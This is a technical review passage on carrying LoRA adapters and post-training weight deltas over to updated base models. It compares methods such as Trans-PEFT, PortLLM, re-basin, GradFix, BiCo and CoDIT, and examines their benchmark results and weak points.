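Companies that serve many customers from one model often keep a single copy of the base and give each customer an adapter, a small trained add-on that stores the change for one task. Updating the base can break every adapter at once, and updates are frequent. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apple updated its on-device model at least three times in roughly the year to June 2026.

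The most common type comes from low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. It freezes the base and learns two thin matrices, B and A, for each weight matrix W that it adapts. The layer then uses

W + BA

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 64, B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, so together they hold 524,288 weights, about 3% as many as W. On GPT-3, the method could cut the number of trained weights by a factor of 10,000.

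The product BA is a weight change, so adding an old adapter to an updated base uses the same arithmetic as adding a post-training delta. But BA can change a matrix in only as many directions as its rank, while a full delta can change it in any direction. A full delta also produces a whole assistant's behaviour, whereas an adapter usually adds one skill and a tendency to answer in the format of its training examples.

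### Maths and coding adapters on newer bases

In *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained rank-64 adapters on older base models with 7 billion weights, then moved them to the next version of each model. They trained the maths adapters on 100,000 worked problems and the coding adapters on 105,000 examples. The table gives scores in percent. "Masked" adapters were made with a remedy explained below.

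| Base | Adapter | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 | Trained on Qwen 2 | 80.97 | 44.10 | 62.80 | 68.52 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Old, unchanged | 40.03 | 32.08 | 75.61 | 69.84 |
| | Old, masked | 84.61 | 47.66 | 79.27 | 74.07 |
| | Retrained | 84.91 | 49.32 | 75.00 | 71.96 |
| InternLM 2 | Trained on InternLM 2 | 74.37 | 28.88 | 47.56 | 62.43 |
| InternLM 2.5 | Old, unchanged | 39.50 | 25.34 | 59.76 | 62.70 |
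| | Old, masked | 77.56 | 38.86 | 64.02 | 63.49 |
| | Retrained | 79.61 | 39.08 | 63.41 | 64.81 |

On both model families, the transferred maths adapter scores about half as much on GSM8K as a retrained one. Three more Qwen runs with different random seeds averaged 37.73%, so the low score wasn't due to an unlucky run. The coding adapters show no such gap. On HumanEval, the transferred adapter does better on Qwen 2.5 than it did on Qwen 2, and it solves one more problem than the retrained adapter.

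Gu and colleagues don't report how the new bases score without an adapter, so retention is unknown. The rise in coding scores could come largely from the better base.

They also moved adapters from DeepSeek 7B to two of its descendants, one trained further on code and the other on maths. The adapters were an older type that inserts small trained layers into the network. The coding adapter transferred well, but the maths adapter became almost unusable on the maths model. The early OLMo 2 deltas also did the most damage to checkpoints that had recently trained on a lot of maths.

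### Lost skill or lost format

The maths scores look odd if the adapter simply lost its skill, because the same adapter loses proportionally more on the easier of the two tests. With one seed, the transferred Qwen model scored 34.19% on school arithmetic and 35.44% on competition problems. A model that can solve a third of the competition problems should solve a much larger share of the school problems.

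Answer format is the most obvious possible cause of the drop in maths scores. Solutions in MetaMathQA, the training data, end with "The answer is:" and a value, a convention that shuyuej copies for another dataset in *metamath_gsm8k*. Gu and colleagues graded with MetaMathQA's own code. If that code looks for the phrase, it marks a correct solution that ends differently as wrong. Coding tests run the program and need no closing phrase, which would explain why those scores survived. But a missing phrase should lower scores on both maths tests, so it can explain the larger loss on GSM8K only if the model omitted the phrase more often there. Gu and colleagues show no sample replies and no scores under a more lenient rule, so the share of the loss due to format is unknown.

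The commonsense tests provide stronger evidence. Gu and colleagues trained one rank-32 adapter on 170,000 questions from eight such tests. Moving it from Qwen 2 to Qwen 2.5 raised its score on the harder ARC science questions from 78.8% to 83.8%, above the 82.3% of a retrained adapter. But its score fell from 73.1% to 18.1% on BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions, and from 93.1% to 35.4% on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage.

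Guessing on BoolQ would score about 50%. A score of 18.1% means the model either mostly gave the opposite of the right answer or, far more plausibly, wrote replies that the grading program couldn't read. About 36% of the replies were readable if the readable answers were guesses, but only 25% if they were as accurate as before. The training data does require a rigid format. *Fed LLM*, a dataset that includes some of the same questions, shows replies such as "the correct answer is answer1".

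Copied adapters can also lose accuracy when output format can't be the cause. Chen and colleagues trained adapters to predict which of 15 tags each of 19 people would give a film. They counted the model's most probable tag as its answer, so wording couldn't lower its accuracy. When they copied the adapters from Qwen3-4B to a later version, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, average accuracy fell from 58.9% to 51.6%, while retraining them on the new version gave 58.3%. After the copy, 23% of previously correct answers became wrong. An adapter trained on other people's tags scored 44.5% on the new version, so the copied adapters kept about half the benefit of personal training. The update also changed how the model encodes word positions, which may have made the loss larger than continued pretraining alone would.

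### Attention and feed-forward layers

Gu and colleagues attribute adapter failures to changes in the feed-forward layers. These models alternate between attention layers, which let each token draw on information from other tokens, and feed-forward layers, which then process each token separately. Earlier research describes the feed-forward layers as the place where a model stores much of its knowledge. Gu and colleagues propose that continued pretraining rearranges this knowledge but hardly changes how the attention layers handle a task. An adapter that relies on knowledge being in a certain place would then fail.

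To support this, they trained separate maths adapters on the old and new versions of Qwen and InternLM, gave all four models the same inputs, and plotted the activations, the numbers each layer produces. The high values fell in similar places for both versions in the attention layers, but not in the feed-forward layers. Many feed-forward layers also increased the overall size of the activations in one version and decreased it in the other. The similar attention activations are some evidence that the 7-billion-weight Qwen 2 and 2.5 have a common origin, which was in doubt for the 1.5-billion versions.

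Other work is consistent with this. In the RoBERTa experiments, Qin, Qian and colleagues found that attention patterns stayed similar after two further rounds of pretraining. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) reports weight changes for several large models after a series of fine-tuning tasks. Relative to their size, the feed-forward output matrices changed about 2.6 times as much as the attention query matrices. However, these changes came from fine-tuning rather than continued pretraining, and the attention weights still moved.

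The plots don't establish that feed-forward changes cause the failure. They compare two models, each with an adapter trained for it, but omit the combination that fails, the new base with the old adapter. They also show only selected dimensions of the eighteenth layer. Gu and colleagues say other layers look much the same, but they give no measure of similarity, so readers have to judge the plots by eye. There is no control, such as two adapters trained on the same base with different seeds, to show how much feed-forward activations vary without a base update.

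The biggest problem is that Gu and colleagues found the same pattern on coding tasks, where old adapters kept working, so changed feed-forward activations can't be enough to break an adapter. A more direct test, which would need no training, is to add only the attention part of the old maths adapter to the new base, then only the feed-forward part, and see which one hurts performance.

### Masking during training

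The remedy, Trans-PEFT, changes how the adapter learns on the old base. Since nobody can predict where an update will move the knowledge, the method makes the feed-forward layers unreliable during training so that the adapter learns not to depend on any part of them. With X as the layer's input, W₁ and W₂ as its two weight matrices (adapter included) and σ as a simple nonlinear function, the layer's output becomes

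z × [m ⊙ σ(XW₁)]W₂

Here m is a random list of zeros and ones that switches off individual values inside the layer, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A single random number z, also zero or one, occasionally switches off the whole layer. Both m and z are redrawn on every pass and are used only during training. The method adds no weights or extra computation, but it can't fix an adapter already trained in the ordinary way.

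It works well. On Qwen 2.5, the masked adapter's GSM8K score is 0.3 points below that of a retrained adapter, and on three of the four InternLM tests the gap is 1.3 points or less in either direction. On the commonsense tests, averaged over all eight, the results in percent were:

| Type of adapter | Old, unchanged | Old, masked | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 69.1 | 84.3 | 85.1 |
| Inserted layers | 76.8 | 85.8 | 87.1 |
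| DoRA, a variant of LoRA | 55.2 | 85.9 | 87.8 |

Of the eight tests, BoolQ stays furthest below retraining with all three types of adapter. With LoRA, masking raises its score from 18.1% to 63.3%, still 9 points below retraining.

The comparison somewhat favours masking, because Gu and colleagues retrained the new adapters without it. Randomly switching off parts of a network is a common way to prevent overfitting, so masking could also have improved the retrained adapters. Masking that dropped whole layers worked best at a rate of 20% and less well at higher rates. Gu and colleagues found this rate by testing on the new base, which a developer who trains before the update can't do.

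The masking results are also better evidence about the cause than the plots are. When Gu and colleagues masked the attention layers instead, the DeepSeek maths adapter transferred about as badly as an ordinary one. Masking both types of layer was worse than masking only the feed-forward layers. So the location of the randomness matters, as their explanation predicts. But attention masking may stop the adapter from learning the task properly, and a chart of one type of adapter on one model family can't rule that out.

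### The theoretical bound

Gu and colleagues also give a limit on how much an adapter's loss can change when the base does. With B as the old base, D as the new one and δ as the adapter, it is

|L(D + δ) − L(B + δ)| ≤ λρ + 2β‖δ_F − δ′_F‖ + C(p + q)

Here ρ is the largest possible change in the feed-forward weights, and λ is the largest possible change in the loss per unit of change in the base. The middle term compares the adapter's feed-forward part, δ_F, with the ideal one for the new base, δ′_F, and β measures how sensitive the loss is to that part. The probability of masking a value is p, the probability of dropping a layer is q, and C is a constant.

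The proof assumes that the attention weights hardly change, that the feed-forward weights change by at most ρ, and that the loss is no steeper than the bounds set by λ and β. It also assumes that the loss is the sum of an attention part and a feed-forward part. The last assumption is doubtful because feed-forward layers take the attention layers' output as input, so the effects of the two kinds of layer multiply, as in the two-weight model of the first section.

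Even if all the assumptions hold, the bound doesn't explain why masking helps. The two losses on its left side involve the same adapter and differ only in the base. The limits on weight change and steepness alone therefore keep the difference between the losses below λρ, plus a negligible amount for attention, whether or not the adapter was masked. The other two terms only loosen the bound, and the masking rates only increase it. Gu and colleagues argue that masking shrinks the middle term, but they never measure it.

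### Smaller updates in PortLLM

Results were much better a year earlier, when Khan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PortLLM*, moved adapters of rank 8 between versions of Mistral 7B. They also scored the new base without an adapter, so retention can be calculated:

| Test | New base | Old adapter | Retrained adapter | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 87.46 | 90.24 | 90.67 | 87% |
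| SST-2 (sentiment) | 82.91 | 96.10 | 96.22 | 99% |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 74.75 | 88.73 | 89.20 | 97% |
| RTE (inference) | 75.09 | 89.17 | 89.89 | 95% |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 75.06 | 85.01 | 86.05 | 91% |
| WNLI (inference) | 57.72 | 83.10 | 82.08 | 104% |
| GSM8K | 15.16 | 41.32 | 34.95 | 132% |

The old adapters probably kept working mainly because the update to the base was small. Khan and colleagues made the new base by training a rank-64 adapter on OpenOrca, a set of instructions with answers. They call this continued pretraining, but it is closer to a light round of post-training, and far smaller than the step between two official releases. When they updated all the weights on the same data, the old GSM8K adapter still raised the new base from 20.55% to 41.24%, so the adapters didn't survive because the update was low-rank.

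A fault in the answer format would also have gone mostly unnoticed in these tasks. Six of the seven tests require a choice between two answers, and Khan and colleagues scored GSM8K with flexible matching because the models did so badly under the strict rule. Training on OpenOrca may also have given the base some arithmetic ability that the adapter lacked, which would explain retention above 100%. Task type can't be the whole explanation, because BoolQ appears in both studies. An old adapter scores 90.24% on it after the small update and 18.1% after the official one. The size of the update and the method of grading remain as possible explanations.

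Khan and colleagues' own explanation is weak because it measures the difference between the old adapter and a retrained one against the whole patched model instead of against the adapter. They show that the difference is 79 to 194 times smaller than the patched model and conclude that it is negligible. But any adapter is tiny compared with the model it modifies, so by the same reasoning leaving the adapter out would be harmless, and their scores show that it isn't.

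In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on raw text from biomedical papers, product reviews, computer science papers and news, in that order. After each stage, they tested an old MMLU adapter on the updated base. The adapter always did worse than on the original base but better than no adapter. Among the updated bases, it did best after news, the last stage. This matches what Qin, Qian and colleagues found with RoBERTa, although Xu and colleagues used only 48,000 training sequences per subject and the RoBERTa team used 25.6 million. In both cases, the type of text seems to matter more than the amount.

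### Retraining from the old adapter

As with the OLMo 2 deltas, an old adapter that no longer works well can still be a good starting point for retraining. Qin, Qian and colleagues compared starting points on six tasks after RoBERTa's biomedical training. Average scores were 77.7% from random weights, 79.6% from an old adapter for the same task, and 78.5% from an old adapter for a different kind of task.

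Xu and colleagues found that reusing an old adapter mainly saved training time. After an OpenOrca update to Llama 3.1, a new adapter for judging whether one sentence follows from another needed 71 hours to reach 91% accuracy. Starting from the old adapter took about 32 hours. Their own method, which starts from a weighted mix of the old adapter and a compressed copy of the base's update, took 8 hours, excluding the time needed to find the mixing weights. Final accuracy differed by less than two points.

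Chen and colleagues found no such benefit. Retraining from the copied film-tag adapter ended a point lower than retraining from a general film-tag adapter made for the new base model. An old personal adapter may therefore be a useful starting point only when nobody has trained a similar adapter on the new base model.

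## Repairing a delta that no longer fits: Llama 3.1 derivatives

Further fine-tuning repaired the worst of the OLMo 2 maths deltas, and halving the delta fixed the language of Chinese-LLaMA's replies but weakened its refusals. Other researchers have tried to correct the delta itself before adding it to a new base. The right correction depends on what went wrong. For example, the new model may have the same parts as the old one in a different order, which can ruin a delta even when the two models behave identically.

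### Two hidden units in a different order

A hidden unit computes one number from a layer's input and passes it to the next layer. Suppose a tiny network has two positive inputs, x and y, and two hidden units. Unit 1 copies x, unit 2 copies y, and the output is 2 × unit 1 + 5 × unit 2, or 2x + 5y. If we swap the units along with all their connections, unit 1 copies y, unit 2 copies x, and their output weights are 5 and 2. The output is still 2x + 5y, so the two networks behave identically on every input.

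Suppose post-training on the first network added 1 to the output weight of unit 1, which strengthens the effect of x. The same delta does something else to the swapped network:

| Order of units | Delta | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Add 1 to unit 1's output weight | 2x + 5y | 3x + 5y |
| Swapped | Add 1 to unit 1's output weight | 2x + 5y | 2x + 6y |
| Swapped | Add 1 to unit 2's output weight | 2x + 5y | 3x + 5y |

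On the swapped network, the unchanged delta strengthens y instead of x. Reordering the delta to match the network repairs it completely.

Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, give the general rule. Let W be the weights entering a layer, b its biases (constants added to each unit) and V the weights leaving it. If P is a matrix that reorders the units and Pᵀ reverses the reordering, then

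W → PW, b → Pb, V → VPᵀ

leaves the network's output unchanged, because the layer applies the same nonlinear function to every unit. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 such units in each of its 32 feed-forward layers, so the number of equivalent orders is astronomical. Its attention heads, which are separate parts of an attention layer that work in parallel, can also change places. But its 32 heads share some of their weights in eight groups, so only reorderings that keep the groups together leave the model unchanged.

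### Thirteen models in their original order

The Qwen deltas may have failed because Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5 were trained separately and ended up with their units in different orders. Correcting the order can make separately trained networks compatible. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) reports straight paths with little or no added loss between independently trained GPT-2 models, after correcting for reordering and related symmetries.

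A drifted base starts from the old base's weights, so its units are much less likely to be reordered. To swap places, two units would each have to turn gradually into the other. The swap wouldn't lower the loss, so training doesn't push the units toward it.

*merge-accuracy*, an unsigned 2026 dataset on Hugging Face, tests this on four Llama 3.1 8B models that other groups had trained further on new languages. The models come from Swallow (Japanese), Typhoon 2 (Thai) and SEA-LION (Indonesian). For each model, *merge-accuracy* searches for the reordering of feed-forward units and attention heads that best matches it to the original base. It then adds Meta's official chat delta to the model, once unchanged and once reordered to match.

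In all four cases, the best reordering left the order unchanged. Each transferred model was therefore bit-for-bit identical with and without alignment, and had the same scores. A quicker screen of other derivatives, including a safety model and models trained on specialist domains, gave the same result. In total, all 13 released Llama 3.1 8B derivatives tested had kept the base model's order.

A search that always returned "no reordering" would have produced the same result, so the makers also ran a control. They took one of the real language models and scrambled its units at random, in a way that left its behaviour unchanged, then repeated the transfer. These are the strict IFEval scores, as fractions of 1:

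| Model | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Language model, no delta | 0.175 |
| Scrambled model plus unchanged delta | 0.110 |
| Scrambled model plus aligned delta | 0.355 |
| Unscrambled model plus unchanged delta | 0.375 |

The unchanged delta made the scrambled model worse at following instructions than it was with no delta. Alignment recovered 0.180 of the 0.200 that the delta adds to the unscrambled model. All four scores are multiples of 0.005, which suggests the makers used 200 prompts. If so, the remaining gap of 0.020 is only four prompts.

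The search can therefore detect and repair reordering, which makes its failure to find any in real models more convincing. If a chat delta loses some of its effect on one of these models, the cause must be something else, such as the interaction between drift and delta described in the first section.

### The language model that the delta did not help

The chat delta raised instruction following well above the drifted model's own level in three of the four language models. The dataset's description doesn't identify the fourth or give its scores, though the accompanying files include results for each model at each strength of the delta. The description gives no token counts, so the absence of reordering can't be tied to a particular amount of continued pretraining.

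SEA-LION is a possible candidate for the failure. According to *SEA-LION*, the project's own paper, its developers did their continued pretraining and fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is Meta's finished assistant rather than its base. If the dataset includes that model, its weights were already B + δ + d before the test. Adding the delta again would give

B + d + 2δ

which amounts to a scaling coefficient of 2. When Cao and colleagues varied the strength of a Llama delta, performance mostly peaked near 1, and they stopped at 1.5. A double dose could well fail even though every unit was in the right place. But this is a guess, because nothing in the dataset's description links the failure to SEA-LION.

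### How far to trust the dataset

The dataset has no listed author. Cross-Mergeability, a Hugging Face organisation with one listed member, hosts a dataset with the same name, so it may have come from there, but this isn't confirmed. The four fully tested models and ten screened ones add up to 14, not 13, so one model probably appears in both groups.

The makers wrote their own scoring code because EleutherAI's standard testing program wasn't available to them. They tested the code by scoring Pythia 1.4B on a multiple-choice science test and got 84.6%, close to the published 86.5%. This result supports their multiple-choice scores but not their IFEval scores, which depend on different code. Their best IFEval score in the control, 37.5%, is less than half of what Lin and colleagues reported for the official Llama 3.1 assistant. It is close to Jindal and colleagues' 35.49%, so a missing chat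 template may again be the reason. If so, the four scores in the control are still comparable with one another.

The alignment code deserves more suspicion. The makers found that a shared library they used reordered some attention weights without reordering the matching ones, which wrecked Llama 3.1's output. They replaced that part and confirmed that their version changes the output by no more than about one part in a million. Mergeability, a similarly named organisation, had a comparable problem. In the model card for *codegen-mono-multi*, it warns people not to use the aligned merges, because a bug left 90.8% of one important group of weights in the old order.

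Errors like these would damage a model whose units the code had moved. They are less likely to explain the main result, because the code moved no units there and the corrected code restored the scrambled model. But the result may not extend beyond Llama 3.1 8B or to much longer training at high learning rates.

### Re-basin: reordering the delta

When two bases were trained separately, reordering is a sensible first repair. Researchers call the method re-basin, after the "basin" of low loss around a trained model. Rinaldi and colleagues designed a version for transformers that needs no training data and works in three steps.

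The first step matches the attention heads of the old base to those of the new one by comparing the singular values of their weight matrices. These values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Reordering the units inside a head doesn't change them, so the method can pair the heads before working out the order of their units.

The method then matches individual units, both within each pair of heads and in the feed-forward layers. It multiplies corresponding weights of the two models, adds up the products and looks for the order of units that gives the largest sum. The order chosen for one layer affects the next, so the method revisits the layers until the order stops changing.

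Finally, it applies the same reordering, written π, to the delta and adds the result to the new base:

T = D + απ(δ)

Finding π takes work only once per pair of bases, after which a developer can move any number of deltas between them.

Rinaldi and colleagues tested this on CLIP, a model that connects images with text, by moving a fine-tuning delta between two versions pretrained on different datasets. On satellite photographs, the new version scored 49.0% without fine-tuning. Adding the unchanged delta lowered this by 7.6 points, while adding the reordered delta raised it by 5.0. On photographs of house numbers, the unchanged delta lowered the score by 22.0 points and the reordered delta raised it by 3.6.

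The repair therefore prevented most of the harm but transferred little of the skill. The fine-tuned source models scored well above 95% on both tests. If fine-tuning the new version directly would work as well, reordering retained at most about a tenth of the possible gain. Reordering did protect other abilities. The unchanged satellite delta cut accuracy on an unrelated image test by 16 points, while the reordered one cut it by less than 0.1 points.

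Gains on four text-classification tasks, tested with CLIP's text encoder, ranged from 2.5 to 6.5 points. These models choose among fixed labels and don't generate replies, so the results provide little evidence about an assistant's behaviour.

### GradFix: dropping changes that point the wrong way

A delta can contain harmful changes even when every unit is in the right place. GradFix, the method in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, removes them one weight at a time. It needs a few labelled examples of the task and the gradient of the loss at the new base, which shows, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly.

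Suppose the delta would raise one weight by 3 and lower another by 2, but the gradient shows that raising either weight would reduce the new model's loss. GradFix keeps the first change and drops the second. With g as the gradient, m as a list of ones and zeros, and i as the position of a weight, the rule is

mᵢ = 1 if δᵢ and −gᵢ have the same sign, and 0 otherwise

T = D + α(m ⊙ δ)

Every change that GradFix keeps is in a direction that should lower the loss. The estimated total effect is −α times the sum of |gᵢ| × |δᵢ| over the kept weights, so it can't be positive.

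This guarantee holds only for small enough steps, because the gradient describes the loss at the new base and may be wrong further away. It also assumes that the signs are correct. GradFix estimates each sign by majority vote across examples. If each example has a 60% chance of giving the right sign, the paper's formula guarantees only about a 63% chance that a vote of 50 independent examples will be right. The actual chance may be higher, but the guarantee is weak when examples are scarce and gradients are noisy.

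In tests on CLIP with one labelled image per class, GradFix raised average accuracy on five tasks from 54.5% to 64.5%, while fresh fine-tuning on the full data reached 94.7%. A mask with random signs left accuracy at 54.5%, so the improvement didn't come just from adding less of the delta. Taking the signs from the freshly fine-tuned model instead of estimating them raised accuracy to 85.7%, so the old delta contained many useful changes that GradFix failed to identify from so few examples.

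The language experiment moved fine-tuning from T5 v1.1, an older text model, to FLAN-T5, which had also learned from instructions. These are average scores on five tests of how pairs of texts relate, such as whether one sentence follows from another:

| Version of FLAN-T5 | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No task training | 43.5 |
| Plus unchanged delta | 42.1 |
| Fine-tuned on 50 examples per class | 42.3 |
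| Plus GradFix delta, same 50 examples | 58.5 |
| Fine-tuned on all the data | 89.4 |

GradFix retained about a third of the gain from full fine-tuning. It also did much better than training on the same few examples alone, so the old delta supplied something those examples didn't. However, the target model started near chance on all five tests. The experiment therefore shows that GradFix can recover a narrow skill, but it doesn't show that GradFix can restore an assistant's many habits together.

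### BiCo: translating both sides of the delta

Reordering assumes that each unit in one model has a single counterpart in the other. But two models may spread the same information across their units differently, so one unit in the old model may correspond to a mixture of units in the new one. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, BiCo, that allows for such mixtures. BiCo starts from how fine-tuning creates a delta.

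In one step of ordinary gradient descent, the change to a layer's weight matrix is

−η × gᵀx

Here x is the layer's input vector, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, and η is the learning rate. The delta is the sum of these changes over all the training steps. Each change combines a layer input and an output gradient from the old model, so moving the delta to another model requires translating both.

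Son and colleagues run the same examples through the old and new bases and record the inputs and output gradients at every layer. They then find the rotation that best maps the old model's inputs to the new model's, and another that does the same for the gradients. If R_in and R_out are these rotations, the new delta is

δ′ = R_outᵀ δ R_in

Reordering is a special case in which each rotation only moves units around. BiCo can also connect models whose layers have different widths, which simple addition can't do. The derivation is not exact for most modern training, though, because common optimisers adjust each weight's step separately.

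BiCo did much better than the other repairs when Son and colleagues compared them on eight image tasks. They moved fine-tuning between two CLIP models of the same size that had been pretrained on different data. GradFix and BiCo used five labelled images per class. The last column is calculated from the average scores:

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| New base, no delta | 62.2 | 0% |
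| Unchanged delta | 54.2 | −26% |
| Re-basin | 63.7 | 5% |
| GradFix | 70.8 | 28% |
| BiCo | 80.0 | 58% |
| Fresh fine-tuning | 92.9 | 100% |

Both translations are necessary. With 100 examples in total, translating only the inputs gave 61.2%, slightly worse than adding no delta, and translating only the output gradients gave 70.5%. Translating both gave 79.7%.

The language results depend more on the amount of labelled data. Son and colleagues moved the delta of a 3-billion-weight T5 model to a smaller T5, then trained a simple classifier on its internal activations. With 50 examples, BiCo raised average accuracy from 54.7% to 67.0%. With 200 examples, the gain was smaller, from 71.1% to 76.1%, because the classifier had already learned more from the data.

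### What the repairs might do for a chat model

None of the papers on re-basin, GradFix or BiCo tests a chat model whose base went through continued pretraining. They test image models and text classifiers, and mostly move deltas between separately pretrained models. The closest evidence comes from *merge-accuracy*, which tries re-basin's idea on real language models, where there was nothing to reorder.

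GradFix has a better chance of helping a drifted base because it uses the gradient of the loss at that base. Hidekel and Raviv found that the gradient at the model receiving an update predicts the update's effect much better than the gradient at a shared ancestor does. BiCo could also correct changes in a model's activations that don't involve reordering. But BiCo estimates its rotations from a small set of examples, and if drift has barely changed the activations, errors in those estimates could do more harm than leaving the delta unchanged.

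Both methods would also need examples of everything the delta is supposed to preserve. A GradFix mask based on maths problems keeps changes that help with maths, but it might remove changes that make the model refuse dangerous requests. Adding harmful prompts with suitable refusals to the examples could help, but a developer would still have to test behaviour that the examples don't cover.

### CoDIT: carrying post-training over as text

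Another way around a badly fitting delta is to avoid moving weights altogether. CoDIT, the method in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, has an existing assistant write training data for the new base. Instead of recording the assistant's ordinary answers, it favours words that post-training made more likely. At each step, it scores every candidate token by comparing the assistant with its own base:

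score = log(assistant's probability) − log(base's probability)

Suppose both models give one token a probability of 0.5, while a second token gets 0.3 from the assistant and 0.05 from its base. The first token scores 0 and the second scores log 6, or about 1.8, so CoDIT picks the second. This rule alone could select a bizarre token that has a very low probability under the assistant but an even lower one under its base. CoDIT therefore rules out any token whose probability under the assistant is below a set fraction, usually 4 to 7%, of the probability of the assistant's most likely token.

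The researchers used this method to answer 250,333 English requests from real users, then trained new base models on the answers. These are the scores for Llama 3.1 8B after training on answers from three different assistants. WildBench has another model grade replies to real requests, and the AlpacaEval figures are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for length:

| Assistant that wrote the data | WildBench, ordinary answers | WildBench, CoDIT | AlpacaEval, ordinary answers | AlpacaEval, CoDIT |
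|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 44.0 | 48.3 | 47.9 | 44.1 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 42.3 | 48.3 | 42.0 | 46.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48.3 | 54.1 | 41.4 | 52.2 |

CoDIT usually beats ordinary answers, including when the assistant and the new base have different architectures. Its advantage looks smaller with a stronger judge. When GPT-5.5 graded 300 WildBench replies for seven pairs of models, CoDIT led by at most 2.1 points and tied on one pair.

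The researchers describe CoDIT as turning a chat vector into text, but training on that text only loosely recreates the original weight change. In a test on Olmo 3, they trained the assistant's own base model on CoDIT answers and compared the resulting delta with the real one. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.149, compared with 0.132 after training on ordinary answers. The behaviour may still be similar, as it was for the diffusion deltas.

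### What CoDIT costs

CoDIT saves much less work than adding a delta because the new base still needs ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The researchers made two passes over the full dataset, about 980 steps of 512 examples each, on four Nvidia H100 chips. This takes as much compute as training on any other dataset of the same size and length.

Generating data with CoDIT takes more time and memory than generating ordinary answers. For 5,000 requests with Qwen 3 8B, CoDIT took 1,477 seconds and 183 gigabytes of memory, compared with 941 seconds and 92 gigabytes. The researchers multiply time by memory and find that CoDIT uses 3.14 times as much by that measure. At the same speed, all 250,333 answers would take about 21 hours, compared with 13 for ordinary answers. A developer can reuse the CoDIT answers for later base models, so they need not be generated again with every update.

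CoDIT can still take few resources compared with a full round of fresh post-training. In estimating the resources needed for Llama 3's instruction tuning, Jindal and colleagues assumed 25 million examples, about a hundred times as many as CoDIT used. CoDIT also avoids collecting human answers and can draw on an assistant that has already had preference training and reinforcement learning. In a comparison of two versions of Olmo 3 as the data source, the version with those later stages produced better student models than the one with supervised fine-tuning alone.

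It is less clear how much of an assistant's behavior this preserves. The new bases were ordinary models, not ones changed by continued pretraining, and the researchers did not consider whether the generated answers were harmful. The data also left out the long reasoning that Qwen 3 can write before it answers. A developer who used CoDIT after continued pretraining in Chinese, for example, would also need Chinese requests and answers, or the new assistant might learn to reply in English.
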